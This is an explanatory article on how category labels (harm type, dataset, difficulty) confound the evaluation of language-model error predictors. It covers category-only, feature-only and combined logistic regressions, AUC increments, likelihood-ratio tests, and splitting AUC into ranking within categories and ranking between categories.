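# Category confounds in error prediction: testing what a feature adds beyond group labels

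## Error predictors, prompt categories and the confound between them

An error predictor is a score for a prompt, a response or a whole run of a language model that should be higher when the model fails. Researchers usually judge such a score by how well it separates failures from successes on a benchmark. But most benchmarks mix categories, such as harm types, school subjects, difficulty tiers or older datasets, and models fail far more often in some categories than in others. A score that tracks only a prompt's category will still rank many failures above many successes, so it can look like a good error predictor. Researchers can detect this category confound by testing how much the score improves predictions that already use the category label.

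### What error predictors look like

Some error predictors, such as the well-known semantic entropy, measure uncertainty. To compute semantic entropy, the tester asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers share a group if each implies the other. The score is the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of probability in each group. Ten answers that all mean the same thing give 0, an even split between two meanings gives about 0.69, and ten different meanings give about 2.3. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of hallucination (false or unsupported output), treats a higher value as a higher risk. But a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times also scores 0. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) adds evidence from the probabilities of individual tokens, but consistently confident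 errors remain hard to identify.

A second family of error predictors uses the model's internal states. At every layer, a language model represents each token as a long vector of numbers, its hidden state, and a linear probe is a simple classifier trained on those vectors. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 444 programming tasks. The probe was trained to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass its unit tests, using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. On held-out tasks it reached an AUC (a measure of ranking quality, defined below) of 0.881, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained similar probes on trivia questions, and these also predicted success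 on other knowledge datasets.

The predictors that need the least compute use only the text of the prompt. The crudest of these is prompt length, which does better than one might expect. In Di Cicco's data, the number of tokens alone gave 0.657. Richer predictors use linguistic features and embeddings, which are vectors that represent what a text is about.

### What people use them for

An error predictor can help testers choose which prompts to test when they can't test all of them thoroughly. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench five times each on Qwen 2.5 7B and saw no failures on 4,923 of them. They ranked these apparently clean prompts with a model that used only text features and embeddings, then checked the ranking against a separate run of 150 generations per prompt.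 In that run, 40.8% of the prompts in the top tenth of the ranking produced a failure, compared with 16.0% of all the apparently clean prompts, a ratio of 2.54. A tester who resampled only the top tenth would therefore find about a quarter of the hidden failures, compared with about a tenth if the prompts were picked at random.

Error predictors can also be used while the model is running. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) uses a probe score to decide when a student model queries a teacher model. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) proposes a router that sends low-risk queries to a low-compute hallucination check and the rest to checks that need five extra generations. A developer could also use a score to withhold a doubtful answer or pass it to a human.

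### Failure labels, base rates and AUC

Every evaluation of an error predictor starts from a failure label, the yes-or-no record of whether the model got an item wrong. Di Cicco's labels come from unit tests, so few are open to dispute. Safety benchmarks mostly use another AI model as judge, and its labels are noisier. When one of the Broadwaters scored 200 responses by hand without seeing the judge's labels, the two agreed on 80% of the responses.

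A category is a group label on a prompt, such as a harm type, topic, source benchmark or template. Its base rate is the share of its prompts on which the model fails. A judge that errs more often in one category than in another will shift the measured base rates even if the model's behaviour doesn't change.

AUC (often written AUROC) stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with a tie counting as half. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them all does not change the AUC. Here is a made-up example with three failures and three successes.

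| Question | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| History 1 | failure | 0.9 |
| History 2 | failure | 0.6 |
| History 3 | success | 0.7 |
| Science 1 | failure | 0.4 |
| Science 2 | success | 0.4 |
| Science 3 | success | 0.2 |

Three failures and three successes make nine pairs. The failure at 0.9 ranks above all three successes, which adds 3 points. The failure at 0.6 ranks below the success at 0.7 and above the other two, which adds 2. The failure at 0.4 ranks below the success at 0.7, ties with the one at 0.4 and ranks above the one at 0.2, which adds 1.5. The total is 6.5 out of 9, so the AUC is 0.72.

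### How far base rates spread

In safety testing, the rate of unsafe responses can differ more than tenfold between hazard categories. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested how well eight open-weight systems resist jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get past a system's safeguards. They first sent the harmful requests without jailbreaks, 24 for each of eleven hazards, for a total of 192 responses per hazard. Of these, 3 responses (1.56%) were unsafe for violent crimes and 39 (20.31%) for sexual content.

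These rates are uncertain because three responses are very few and the 24 requests are not a random sample of their hazard. The automated judge also makes errors. On a validation set of jailbreak responses, it flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. This error rate must be lower for the plain requests, because the judge flagged only 11.08% of those responses in total, but the rate within each hazard is unknown.

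The spread also depends on the test conditions. When the jailbreaks were applied to the same requests, the range of unsafe rates across the eleven hazards narrowed to between 14.78% and 22.66%.

Question answering offers a more extreme case. Cherif gave four compact models, of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, 50 questions from each of three datasets. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions that he uses to represent commonsense reasoning, the models got 5 of 200 answers wrong (2.5%), and all five errors came from a single model. The error rate was 74% on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, and 93% (186 of 200) on TruthfulQA, whose questions play on common misconceptions. The labels come from automatic matching against reference answers, and larger models would have different error rates, but a gap this large is unlikely to be an artefact of the matching.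 Some of the gap probably reflects format, since guesses on multiple-choice questions are sometimes right.

How much error rates differ between categories can depend on how the prompts are grouped, so the choice of grouping has to be checked against the data. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote risky Chinese queries with a range of adversarial techniques. Failure rates on the rewritten queries differed only modestly between harm topics but very widely between techniques. An analyst who checked only topic would have wrongly concluded that categories hardly matter in that dataset.

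### How a category label passes for an error predictor

In the six-question table, the model fails on two of the three history questions and one of the three science questions. Suppose we replace each question's score with the failure rate of its topic, 0.67 for history and 0.33 for science. Both history failures now score higher than both science successes, which gives 4 correctly ordered pairs. The science failure scores lower than the history success, so that pair adds nothing. The remaining four pairs are ties within a topic, which count as half each and add 2. The total is 6 out of 9, or 0.67, even though every question within a topic has the same score. The original score reached 0.72, so most of its apparent skill could have come from the topic label alone.

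The same calculation gives a less favorable result on Cherif's figures. His 600 responses contain about 339 errors and 261 correct answers, which form 88,479 pairs of one error and one correct answer. If each response is scored by the error rate of its dataset, 74,802 pairs are ordered correctly and 11,275 are ties, for an AUC of about 0.91. The best of the six hallucination detectors he tested, a method in which the model rates its own confidence, reached 0.688 on the pooled data. The comparison is a little unfair to the detectors, since they had no access to the name of the dataset and the error rates come from the same responses they rank. Still, it shows how much of the ranking on such a benchmark can be achieved without using the content of any answer.

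The effect is milder for the MLCommons hazards. Scoring each response by the base rate of its hazard gives an AUC of about 0.67 on the plain requests and about 0.55 on the jailbreak versions, where the rates are close together (assuming equal numbers of responses per hazard).

None of this proves that a trained predictor will exploit the category, but the clearest demonstration that one can comes from medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one and 1.2% from the other, so ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both sources reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 and 0.733 on the two hospitals separately. Another network identified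 which hospital an image came from more than 99.9% of the time.

Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Networks trained with a tenfold difference in prevalence between the hospitals performed better on pooled test data than networks trained on a balanced set, but not on data from a third hospital system. This is fairly direct evidence that the networks had learned to use the hospital as a clue.

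The same confound can arise with language models. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, call it the domain shortcut. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a predictor can learn to flag history questions without any information about the model's knowledge of a particular event. They also describe a shortcut based on question type, since a yes-or-no question is easier to get right by luck than an open one. When they broke down LLaMA-3-8B's results on a factual dataset by domain, the rates were skewed towards 0 or 1 instead of clustering around one half, which strongly favours a predictor that relies on the domain shortcut.

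Published results are often hard to interpret for this reason. Di Cicco controlled for prompt length by removing its linear effect from the hidden states, and the probe's AUC fell only from 0.881 to 0.842. But his tasks span easy, medium and hard tiers, and he did not control for tier. Some of the 0.842 could come from hidden states that separate easy problems from hard ones, and the published figures don't show how much. The Broadwaters' ratio of 2.54 has a similar limitation. They kept prompts with the same underlying intent out of the training data for one another, which guards against near-duplicates, but a prompt can still share a broad harm topic with many training prompts of different intent. The ratio alone therefore cannot show whether the ranking identifies risky prompts or only risky topics.

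### Why the difference matters

Whether this is a problem depends on what the score is for. Many decisions concern whole categories. A safety team may want to know where to write more test prompts, which topics a product should decline to handle, or where to set a detector's alarm threshold. (Cherif recommends a separate threshold for each domain because error rates vary between domains.) A score that captures the difficulty of the category is useful for these decisions, though a table of base rates would often work as well without a predictor. When prompts arrive without labels, as they do in most deployed systems, a score that recovers the topic has some practical value.

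Other decisions are made within a single category. Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers only medical questions and wants to send the riskiest 5% of them to a nurse. Every question has the same topic label, so a score that reflects only the topic would do no better than chance. Its AUC might drop from 0.9 on the benchmark to 0.5 on the company's traffic. Such a score also couldn't pick out the failing run when a model or an agent attempts one task several times, since every attempt has the same label. These decisions need a signal that varies within the category. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports one in hidden states that still holds between two answers to the same question.

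A pooled AUC mixes the two abilities, so it cannot show on its own which kind of decision the score can support. Separating them requires three models that predict failure, all evaluated on held-out data. The category-only model uses just the category label, the feature-only model uses just the score or feature under test, and the combined model uses both. The difference in AUC between the combined and category-only models measures what the feature adds.

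## Fitting the category-only, feature-only and combined models

All three models are logistic regressions, which predict a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Let p be the probability that the language model fails on a prompt. A logistic regression sets the log-odds of failure, logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), equal to the weighted sum. The log-odds are 0 when p is one half, positive when failure is more likely than success, and negative when failure is less likely.

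The tested feature enters as x. It can be a continuous score such as semantic entropy, or a yes-or-no feature coded as 1 and 0. The category enters through indicator variables. With K categories, d₂ equals 1 for prompts in category 2 and 0 for all other prompts, d₃ equals 1 for prompts in category 3, and so on up to d_K. Category 1 needs no indicator, since a prompt with zeros everywhere can only belong there. The formulas are:

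- Category-only model: logit p = α + γ₂d₂ + … + γ_K d_K
- Feature-only model: logit p = α + βx
- Combined model: logit p = α + γ₂d₂ + … + γ_K d_K + βx

The analyst fits each model separately, so β usually differs between the feature-only and combined models. When x goes up by one, the odds of failure, p / (1 − p), are multiplied by e^β, which is called an odds ratio. This ratio compares prompts from anywhere in the benchmark in the feature-only model, but only prompts that share a category in the combined model. The combined model can therefore expose a category proxy, which is a feature that predicts errors only because it reveals the category.

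Categories need indicator variables because they have no order. Coding history as 1, science as 2 and law as 3 in a single variable would force the log-odds to change by the same amount from history to science as from science to law.

The category-only model reproduces the base rates exactly. Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, picks coefficients for which the predicted probabilities in each category add up to the number of failures observed there. All prompts in a category have the same indicators and therefore the same predicted probability. If a category has 500 prompts and 50 failures, that probability is 50/500. A lookup table of base rates would give the same predictions, but a regression lets us add a feature.

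Two models are nested when fixing some coefficients of the larger one gives the smaller one. Setting β to 0 in the combined model gives the category-only model, and setting every γ to 0 gives the feature-only model. Neither smaller model is nested in the other. The combined model always fits the data used for fitting at least as well as either smaller model, because its coefficients can be set to match either one, but it can do worse on held-out data.

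### Where the comparison comes from

Medical statisticians use this comparison to decide whether a new biomarker is worth adding to what doctors already know. Cancer recurrence, for instance, depends on tumour size and stage, so Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, compare a model of the established variables with a model of those variables plus the new marker, rather than with the marker alone. Language researchers arrived at part of this comparison separately. In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier that never saw the premise. On the large SNLI dataset it was right 69% of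 the time, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label and 89.3% for the best full system of the time. It did better than guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses a baseline of this kind. The hypothesis-only classifier corresponds to the category-only model here, since both measure how well one can predict from information that should not be enough. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, then applied the nested comparison to hidden states by training one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline and the hidden state together, and taking the difference in performance.

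### Two categories and three features

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 prompts, 500 belong to category A and 500 to category B. The language model fails on 50 prompts in A and 250 in B, which makes 300 failures and 700 successes. Pairing each failure with each success gives 210,000 pairs.

The category-only model predicts 0.1 for every prompt in A and 0.5 for every prompt in B. It therefore ranks the 250 failures in B above the 450 successes in A, which makes 112,500 correct pairs. It misranks the 12,500 pairs that combine a failure in A with a success in B. The other 85,000 pairs are ties because both prompts are in the same category. Each tie counts as half a correct pair, which adds 42,500. The AUC is 155,000 / 210,000 = 0.738.

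Now add three yes-or-no features, one at a time. A feature "fires" on a prompt when its value is 1.

- The proxy fires on 20% of the prompts in A and 80% of those in B, whether the model fails or not. A keyword that is common in B would behave like this.
- The fine-grained feature fires on 60% of failures and 20% of successes, in both categories.
- The masked feature fires on 90% of failures and 60% of successes in A, and on 40% of failures and 10% of successes in B.

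For the fine-grained feature, the counts are as follows.

| Group | Failures | Successes | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, feature fires | 150 | 50 | 75.0% |
| B, feature does not fire | 100 | 200 | 33.3% |
| A, feature fires | 30 | 90 | 25.0% |
| A, feature does not fire | 20 | 360 | 5.3% |

The combined model reproduces these four failure rates, so it ranks the groups in the order of the table. Each of the 150 failures in the top group outranks the 650 successes in the groups below and ties with the 50 in its own group. With a tie counted as half a point, this adds 150 × 675 = 101,250 points. The other groups add 55,000, 12,150 and 3,600, for a total of 172,000 and an AUC of 0.819. This is 17,000 points more than the category-only model's 155,000, and all of the extra points come from pairs within the same category, which the category-only model leaves tied.

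The odds ratios come from the same table. In A, the odds of failure are 30/90 when the feature fires and 20/360 when it doesn't, a ratio of 6. In B, they are 150/50 and 100/200, also a ratio of 6. For the masked feature, the odds are 45/270 and 5/180 in A and 100/25 and 150/225 in B, so both ratios are again 6.

| Feature | Odds ratio, A and B pooled | Odds ratio within A and within B | Feature-only AUC | Category-only AUC | Combined AUC | AUC increment |
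|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 3.3 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0 |
| Fine-grained | 6.0 | 6 | 0.700 | 0.738 | 0.819 | 0.081 |
| Masked | 1.3 | 6 | 0.531 | 0.738 | 0.799 | 0.061 |

Used alone, the proxy appears to predict failure because it fires on 210 of the 300 failures (70%) and 290 of the 700 successes (41%). This difference comes entirely from B, where both failures and firings are common. When the model also includes the category, the estimate of β is 0 and the ranking is the same as in the category-only model.

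The masked feature has the opposite problem, because pooling the categories hides its association with failure. It fires on 63% of the prompts in A, where failures are rare, and on 25% of those in B, where they are common. Pooled over both categories, it fires on 48% of failures and 42% of successes, so it looks almost useless. The combined model includes the category and recovers the odds ratio of 6. Hedging phrases such as "consult a doctor" could behave this way. A language model might use them in most medical answers and get most of those answers right, but still use them more often in the ones it gets wrong.

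These figures come from ranking the same prompts used to fit the models. That is harmless with three coefficients and 1,000 prompts, but evaluations with real features and many categories need held-out data.

### Reading the three AUCs

Comparing the feature-only AUC with the category-only AUC is an unreliable way to decide whether to keep a feature. In the example, all three features score below the category-only AUC of 0.738, so all three would be rejected, including the two that add real information. The proxy, which adds nothing, would also rank well above the masked feature (0.643 versus 0.531).

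The shortcut fails because it compares the feature with the category label instead of measuring what the feature adds to it. Hewitt and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden state that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it open, as with "run", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on this hidden state would do worse than a probe on word identity. Subtracting the second score from the first would give a negative result, even though the hidden state holds exactly the information that word identity lacks.

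They also found the effect in ELMo, an early language model with two layers above its word embeddings. Measured by subtraction, the lower layer had 0.20 bits more usable information about coarse part of speech than the embeddings, and the upper layer had 0.16 bits more. When the embeddings were part of both probes, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits. So about half of the gap between the layers arose because the upper layer had lost information that the embeddings could supply.

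The shortcut of subtracting the category-only AUC from the feature-only AUC is informative only when the difference is positive. Pepe, Kerr and colleagues (2012), in *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance*, use a classical result from decision theory that no score built from two predictors can have a higher ROC curve at any point than the true probability of failure given both. The best combined ranking is therefore at least as good as the feature-only ranking. If the feature-only AUC is 0.05 higher than the category-only AUC, adding the feature to the category must raise the AUC by at least 0.05, barring estimation error or a badly specified model. A negative difference does not show whether the feature adds anything.

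Published work still often measures what a feature adds by subtracting a baseline's accuracy from the feature-only model's. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, scores hidden-state probes by how much their accuracy exceeds that of the strongest of four prompt-based baselines, two of which include a category-like label. For predicting correct answers on all 784 questions with Qwen3-1.7B, the margin was 2.4 percentage points, within the noise between folds. This is good evidence that most of the probe's accuracy was available from the prompt. But a model combining the baseline with the hidden state could have beaten the baseline by more than 2.4 points, and subtraction can't show whether it would.

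The feature-only AUC is still worth reporting, because together with the increment it helps to diagnose what kind of feature one has.

| Feature-only AUC | AUC increment | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Well above 0.5 | About 0 | The feature is a category proxy. |
| Well above 0.5 | Clearly positive | The feature adds to the category label. Part of its feature-only AUC may still come from the category. |
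| Near 0.5 | Clearly positive | Differences between categories mask a useful feature. |
| Near 0.5 | About 0 | The feature has no use in this form, though it may point in opposite directions in different categories. |

An increment also depends on how much the category already explains. Suppose category B had 450 failures instead of 250. The category-only AUC would rise to 0.900. Adding the fine-grained feature, with the same firing rates and odds ratio of 6, would bring the combined AUC to 0.936, an increment of 0.036 instead of 0.081. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* describes this well-known problem in biomarker research, where a significant marker often doesn't increase the AUC much when the standard model's AUC is already high. A larger increment on a different benchmark therefore doesn't show that one feature is better than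 another.

A category-only AUC near 0.5 means that the grouping explains little. The feature-only and combined models will then often give similar results, and there is little to correct for. Before accepting this result, the tester should try another grouping, such as attack technique instead of harm topic.

Increments can also be negative on held-out data. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) tested whether the first 512 tokens of a reasoning trace help predict success on mathematics problems. The baseline contained the problem's difficulty and topic, five simple statistics of its text, and the identity of the language model. The larger model added fifteen summaries of the early trace, such as entropy. For one of the two outcomes, the held-out AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.78. The interval around the difference included zero, so this doesn't show that the summaries do harm. Fifteen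 extra coefficients can fit noise in a small training set, which makes the ranking of new problems worse.

### Testing the coefficient

The likelihood-ratio test checks whether the feature improves the fit by more than chance would. A model's likelihood is the probability it assigns to the observed outcomes, and analysts work with the logarithm of this probability. In the example, the log-likelihood is −509.1 for the category-only model and −449.3 for the combined model with the fine-grained feature. The test statistic is twice the difference, about 119.7.

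If the feature added nothing, this statistic would follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, since the combined model has one extra coefficient. Only 5% of values from that distribution exceed 3.84, so 119.7 is very strong evidence that the feature adds information. The masked feature gives about 84.0 and the proxy gives 0. The smaller model must include the categories, because testing the proxy against a model with no predictors gives about 70.0, which would lead an analyst to report it as a highly significant error predictor even though it adds nothing beyond the categories.

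The test assumes that the prompts are independent. Ten attempts at one prompt, or ten paraphrases of it, carry less information than ten unrelated prompts, and treating them as independent makes the statistic too large.

A significant coefficient means that the feature adds something, but it may add very little. For example, suppose a weak feature fires on 25% of failures and 20% of successes in both categories, an odds ratio of 1.33. On a benchmark of 10,000 prompts with the same proportions as before, the likelihood-ratio statistic is about 24.6 and the p-value is below one in a million, yet the combined AUC is 0.748, an increment of 0.010. With 1,000 prompts and the same percentages, the statistic would be about 2.5, which is not significant, but the increment would be the same. The statistic grows with the number of prompts, while the AUC depends only on how much the scores of failures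 and successes overlap.

Odds ratios also make predictors look more accurate than they are. According to *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies*, a yes-or-no marker that detects 80% of cases with an odds ratio of 10 also flags about 29% of healthy controls, for an AUC of 0.76. In *Limitations of the Odds Ratio*, Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005) describe two blood markers for pancreatic cancer, one established and one new. The new marker had an odds ratio of 2.54 (p = 0.002) after controlling for the established one. But at a false-positive rate of 5%, adding it raised the share of cancers detected only from 68% to 71%.

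Whether a gain is useful depends on the decision. A tester who has time to review 200 of the 1,000 prompts and knows only the category would pick them from B and find about 100 failures. The fine-grained feature fires on exactly 200 prompts in B, and 150 of them are failures, which is a large improvement. For the weak feature, reviewing the 1,125 highest-ranked prompts out of 10,000 would find 625 failures instead of about 563. This could be worth having if the feature is prompt length, which takes almost no computation, but not if it requires ten extra generations per prompt.

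Pepe, Kerr and colleagues proved that testing the AUC increment for significance tests the same hypothesis as testing the feature's coefficient. When the AUCs are computed from the true failure probabilities, the increment is zero exactly when the feature adds no information about risk. They recommend testing the coefficient once, then estimating the size of the gain.

The second test also tends to miss real effects. Vickers and colleagues simulated studies of 500 patients and compared the likelihood-ratio test with the DeLong test, a popular way to compare two AUCs. When the new predictor was pure noise, the likelihood-ratio test gave a false positive in about 5% of studies, as intended, and the DeLong test in less than 1%. In one setting with a genuine predictor, the likelihood-ratio test detected it in about 60% of studies and the DeLong test in about 10%.

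Vickers and colleagues attribute this to poor statistical properties of AUC comparisons. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, object that the simulations misused the DeLong test, and Pepe, Kerr and colleagues likewise blame the procedure, not the AUC. Both sides warn that a standard DeLong test on the fitted predictions of two nested models is not a fair test of the feature. Current clinical work often follows this advice. *Serum Albumin and Albumin-Based Nutritional-Inflammatory Indices*, a study of heart failure, uses likelihood-ratio tests as its primary evidence and reports the changes in AUC alongside them.

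### Coarse and fine categories

A feature's increment always depends on the chosen categories. Suppose category B is chemistry and consists of 250 calculation questions with 200 failures and 250 recall questions with 50 failures. A feature that fires on exactly the calculation questions would have an increment of 0.089 over the labels A and B, which is larger than the fine-grained feature's increment. But if the tester splits chemistry into calculation and recall, the category-only AUC rises to 0.827 and the increment falls to 0, because the feature is a proxy for a category that the first coding left out.

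This is an argument for fine categories, but they can be too fine. If every prompt is its own category and has a single attempt, the category-only model fits each outcome perfectly and leaves nothing for a feature to explain. With several attempts per prompt, treating each prompt as a category makes sense and is the strictest control available for features that vary between attempts. A feature that depends only on the prompt can't improve predictions under this control, because it is constant within every category.

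It is best to choose two or three groupings in advance, such as the source dataset, the topic and the prompt template, and report how much the feature improves prediction over each. Kazei does something similar with a series of baselines, starting with text features, then adding the domain and finally the category. The domains are science, history, culture and cinema. The categories are well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the model's training cutoff, on which Qwen3-1.7B was right 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5% of the time. The category label records how hard an annotator expected the question to be, so it is a very demanding control.

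A category should never contain the outcome. One of Kazei's probes predicts whether a question concerns events after the cutoff. For this target, the category gives the answer, so the baseline scores a perfect 1.000, and Kazei rightly leaves it out of the comparison.

### Prompts with several labels

A request for a phishing email that impersonates a hospital could count as both fraud and health misinformation. The simplest coding gives each label its own indicator and allows more than one to equal 1 for the same prompt. The category-only model then assumes that the labels' effects on the log-odds add up. It still predicts the right total number of failures for each label, but it may be wrong for particular combinations. If phishing requests in a hospital's name fail far more often than this model predicts, a feature that detects the combination will seem to add information beyond the labels.

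Giving each combination its own category solves this but creates many small groups. Eleven hazards already form 55 possible pairs. A reasonable compromise is to add separate categories only for common combinations. Keeping a single "main" label per prompt is easier, but it discards information that a proxy can then supply. Entering a prompt once per label is worse, because it counts the same outcome several times and makes the likelihood-ratio test's p-values too small.

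### Categories with very few failures

In Cherif's data, three of the four language models made no errors on their 50 ARC-Challenge questions. A category-only model fitted to one of these three has no finite estimate for ARC-Challenge, because the observed failure rate is 0 and the log-odds of 0 are minus infinity. The software instead returns a huge negative coefficient with an even larger standard error. On held-out data, any ARC-Challenge failure would rank below all questions from other categories.

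Adding half a failure and half a success to each category avoids the infinity and puts the estimate at 0.5/51, or about 1%. A more general remedy is to penalize large coefficients, as ridge and lasso regression do. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* (Cook, 2018) mentions these methods as a way to reduce overfitting when a model has many variables. But no remedy can show whether the feature works in a category without failures, because that category has no pair of a failure and a success to compare.

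Another option is to use random intercepts, with the model logit p = μ + u_k + βx, where u_k is the deviation of category k from the average. The analyst assumes that these deviations come from a normal distribution, with a spread estimated from the data. Estimates for small categories move strongly towards the average, while large categories keep roughly their own base rates. Safety researchers already use such models for other purposes. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) included random intercepts for prompts and annotators when testing whether harmful responses depended on the language model and on the use of images.

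Penalties and random intercepts keep the category terms from matching the observed base rates, and a proxy can pick up whatever these terms leave unexplained. The proxy may then get a positive coefficient, and even a positive increment if it helps to put small categories in the right order. To prevent this, the analyst can subtract each category's training-data average from the feature before fitting, so that the feature can no longer indicate which category has the higher base rate. The analyst can also check the within-category AUC, which a pure proxy cannot raise.

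### When a feature works differently across categories

The combined model has a single β, so it assumes the same odds ratio in every category. Long answers might be a sign of trouble in arithmetic and a sign of care in law. Whatever sign β takes, the model would then rank prompts the wrong way round in one of the two subjects. Interaction terms remove the assumption:

logit p = α + γ₂d₂ + … + γ_K d_K + βx + δ₂d₂x + … + δ_K d_K x

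Here β is the feature's effect in category 1, and β + δ_k is its effect in category k. This amounts to fitting a separate regression in each category. A likelihood-ratio test against the combined model, with K − 1 degrees of freedom, shows whether the effects differ between categories by more than chance. The interactions add K − 1 coefficients, and many safety datasets are too small to estimate them. The MLCommons data, for instance, have only three violent-crime failures, which are too few to estimate a separate coefficient for that category. For most evaluations it is sensible to keep the single β in the main analysis and use the interactions as a check.

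Equal odds ratios don't guarantee that a feature is equally useful in every category. Pepe, Janes and colleagues construct a screening marker with an odds ratio of about 507 in both men and women that flags 6% of healthy men for needless follow-up but only 3% of healthy women. The masked feature also has the same odds ratio in both categories, 6, so an interaction test would find no difference in odds ratio. But in A it flags 315 prompts to catch 45 failures, or seven reviews per failure, while in B it flags 125 prompts to catch 100, or 1.25 reviews per failure.

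## Separating ranking within categories from ranking between categories

AUC is computed over pairs of one failure and one success, and the two items in a pair either share a category or come from different ones. Suppose category k contains f_k failures and s_k successes, and the whole benchmark contains F failures and S successes. That makes F × S pairs, of which f_k × s_k lie inside category k. The same-category share, w, is the fraction of all pairs that lie inside a single category:

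w = (f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + … + f_K s_K) / (F × S)

The within-category AUC uses only these pairs, and the between-category AUC uses only the rest. Together they determine the pooled AUC:

pooled AUC = w × within-category AUC + (1 − w) × between-category AUC

The formula follows from counting one point for each correctly ordered pair and half a point for each tie, as before. Same-category pairs contribute w × F × S × (within-category AUC) points, and the other pairs contribute (1 − w) × F × S × (between-category AUC). Adding these and dividing by F × S gives the formula, which holds exactly for any score and any grouping.

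A score that is constant within each category has a within-category AUC of 0.5. Each of the f_k × s_k pairs in category k is a tie and counts as half a point, so the AUC in that category is (f_k s_k / 2) / (f_k s_k) = 0.5. Any weighted average of these AUCs is also 0.5.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two real coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. If every run is scored by the failure rate of its task (0.1 or 0.9), the pooled AUC is 0.900. There are 100 pairs of one failed and one successful run, and the score correctly orders 81 of the 82 pairs that span both tasks. The other 18 pairs are all ties because both runs come from the same task, so the score cannot distinguish a failed run from a successful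 run within a task.

The proof requires the score to be exactly constant within a category. This condition fails when analysts score each item by the failure rate of the other items in its category, as they often do to keep an item's outcome out of its own score. In a category with n items and f failures, each failure then scores (f − 1)/(n − 1) and each success scores f/(n − 1). Every failure ranks below every success, so the within-category AUC is 0. Bulut notes that this result is purely mechanical and that the reference value for "no information" is still 0.5.

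### The three features again

In the two-category example, A has 50 × 450 = 22,500 same-category pairs and B has 250 × 250 = 62,500. Together they make up 85,000 of the 210,000 pairs, so w is 0.405.

A yes-or-no feature ties two items unless it fires on exactly one of them. The fine-grained feature fires on 60% of failures and 20% of successes in each category, so it orders 48% of same-category pairs correctly (0.6 × 0.8), orders 8% wrongly (0.4 × 0.2) and ties the other 44%. Counting each tie as half, its within-category AUC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70. For the masked feature, the shares are 36%, 6% and 58% in both categories, which gives 0.65. The proxy fires equally often on the failures and successes within a category, so its AUC is 0.50.

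| Score | Within-category AUC | Between-category AUC | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category only | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.738 |
| Proxy only | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.643 |
| Fine-grained only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 |
| Masked only | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.531 |
| Category and fine-grained | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.819 |
| Category and masked | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.799 |

The category label and the fine-grained feature have similar pooled AUCs, but only the feature can rank prompts inside a category. The masked feature gains 0.061 over the chance level of 0.5 by ranking prompts inside categories, but it ranks prompts from different categories slightly worse than chance. This removes about half the gain and leaves a pooled AUC of 0.531.

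### Splitting the AUC increment

Writing the formula once for the combined model and once for the category-only model, then subtracting, gives:

AUC increment = w × (within-category AUC of the combined model − 0.5) + (1 − w) × (gain in between-category AUC)

The combined model adds the same category term to every item in a category, so it orders those items by the feature alone. If β is positive, the model's within-category AUC equals the feature's, and computing the within part doesn't require fitting a model. For the fine-grained feature, the within part is 0.405 × 0.20 = 0.081, which is the whole increment.

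The between part is zero here because the combined model still ranks every prompt in B above every prompt in A. A stronger feature can change this order. Suppose a feature fires on 90% of failures and 10% of successes in both categories. Prompts in A on which it fires have a failure rate of 50%, and prompts in B on which it doesn't fire have a rate of 10%, so the combined model ranks the first group above the second. The between-category AUC rises from 0.90 to 0.972. The increment is 0.205, with 0.162 from pairs within categories and 0.043 from pairs between them.

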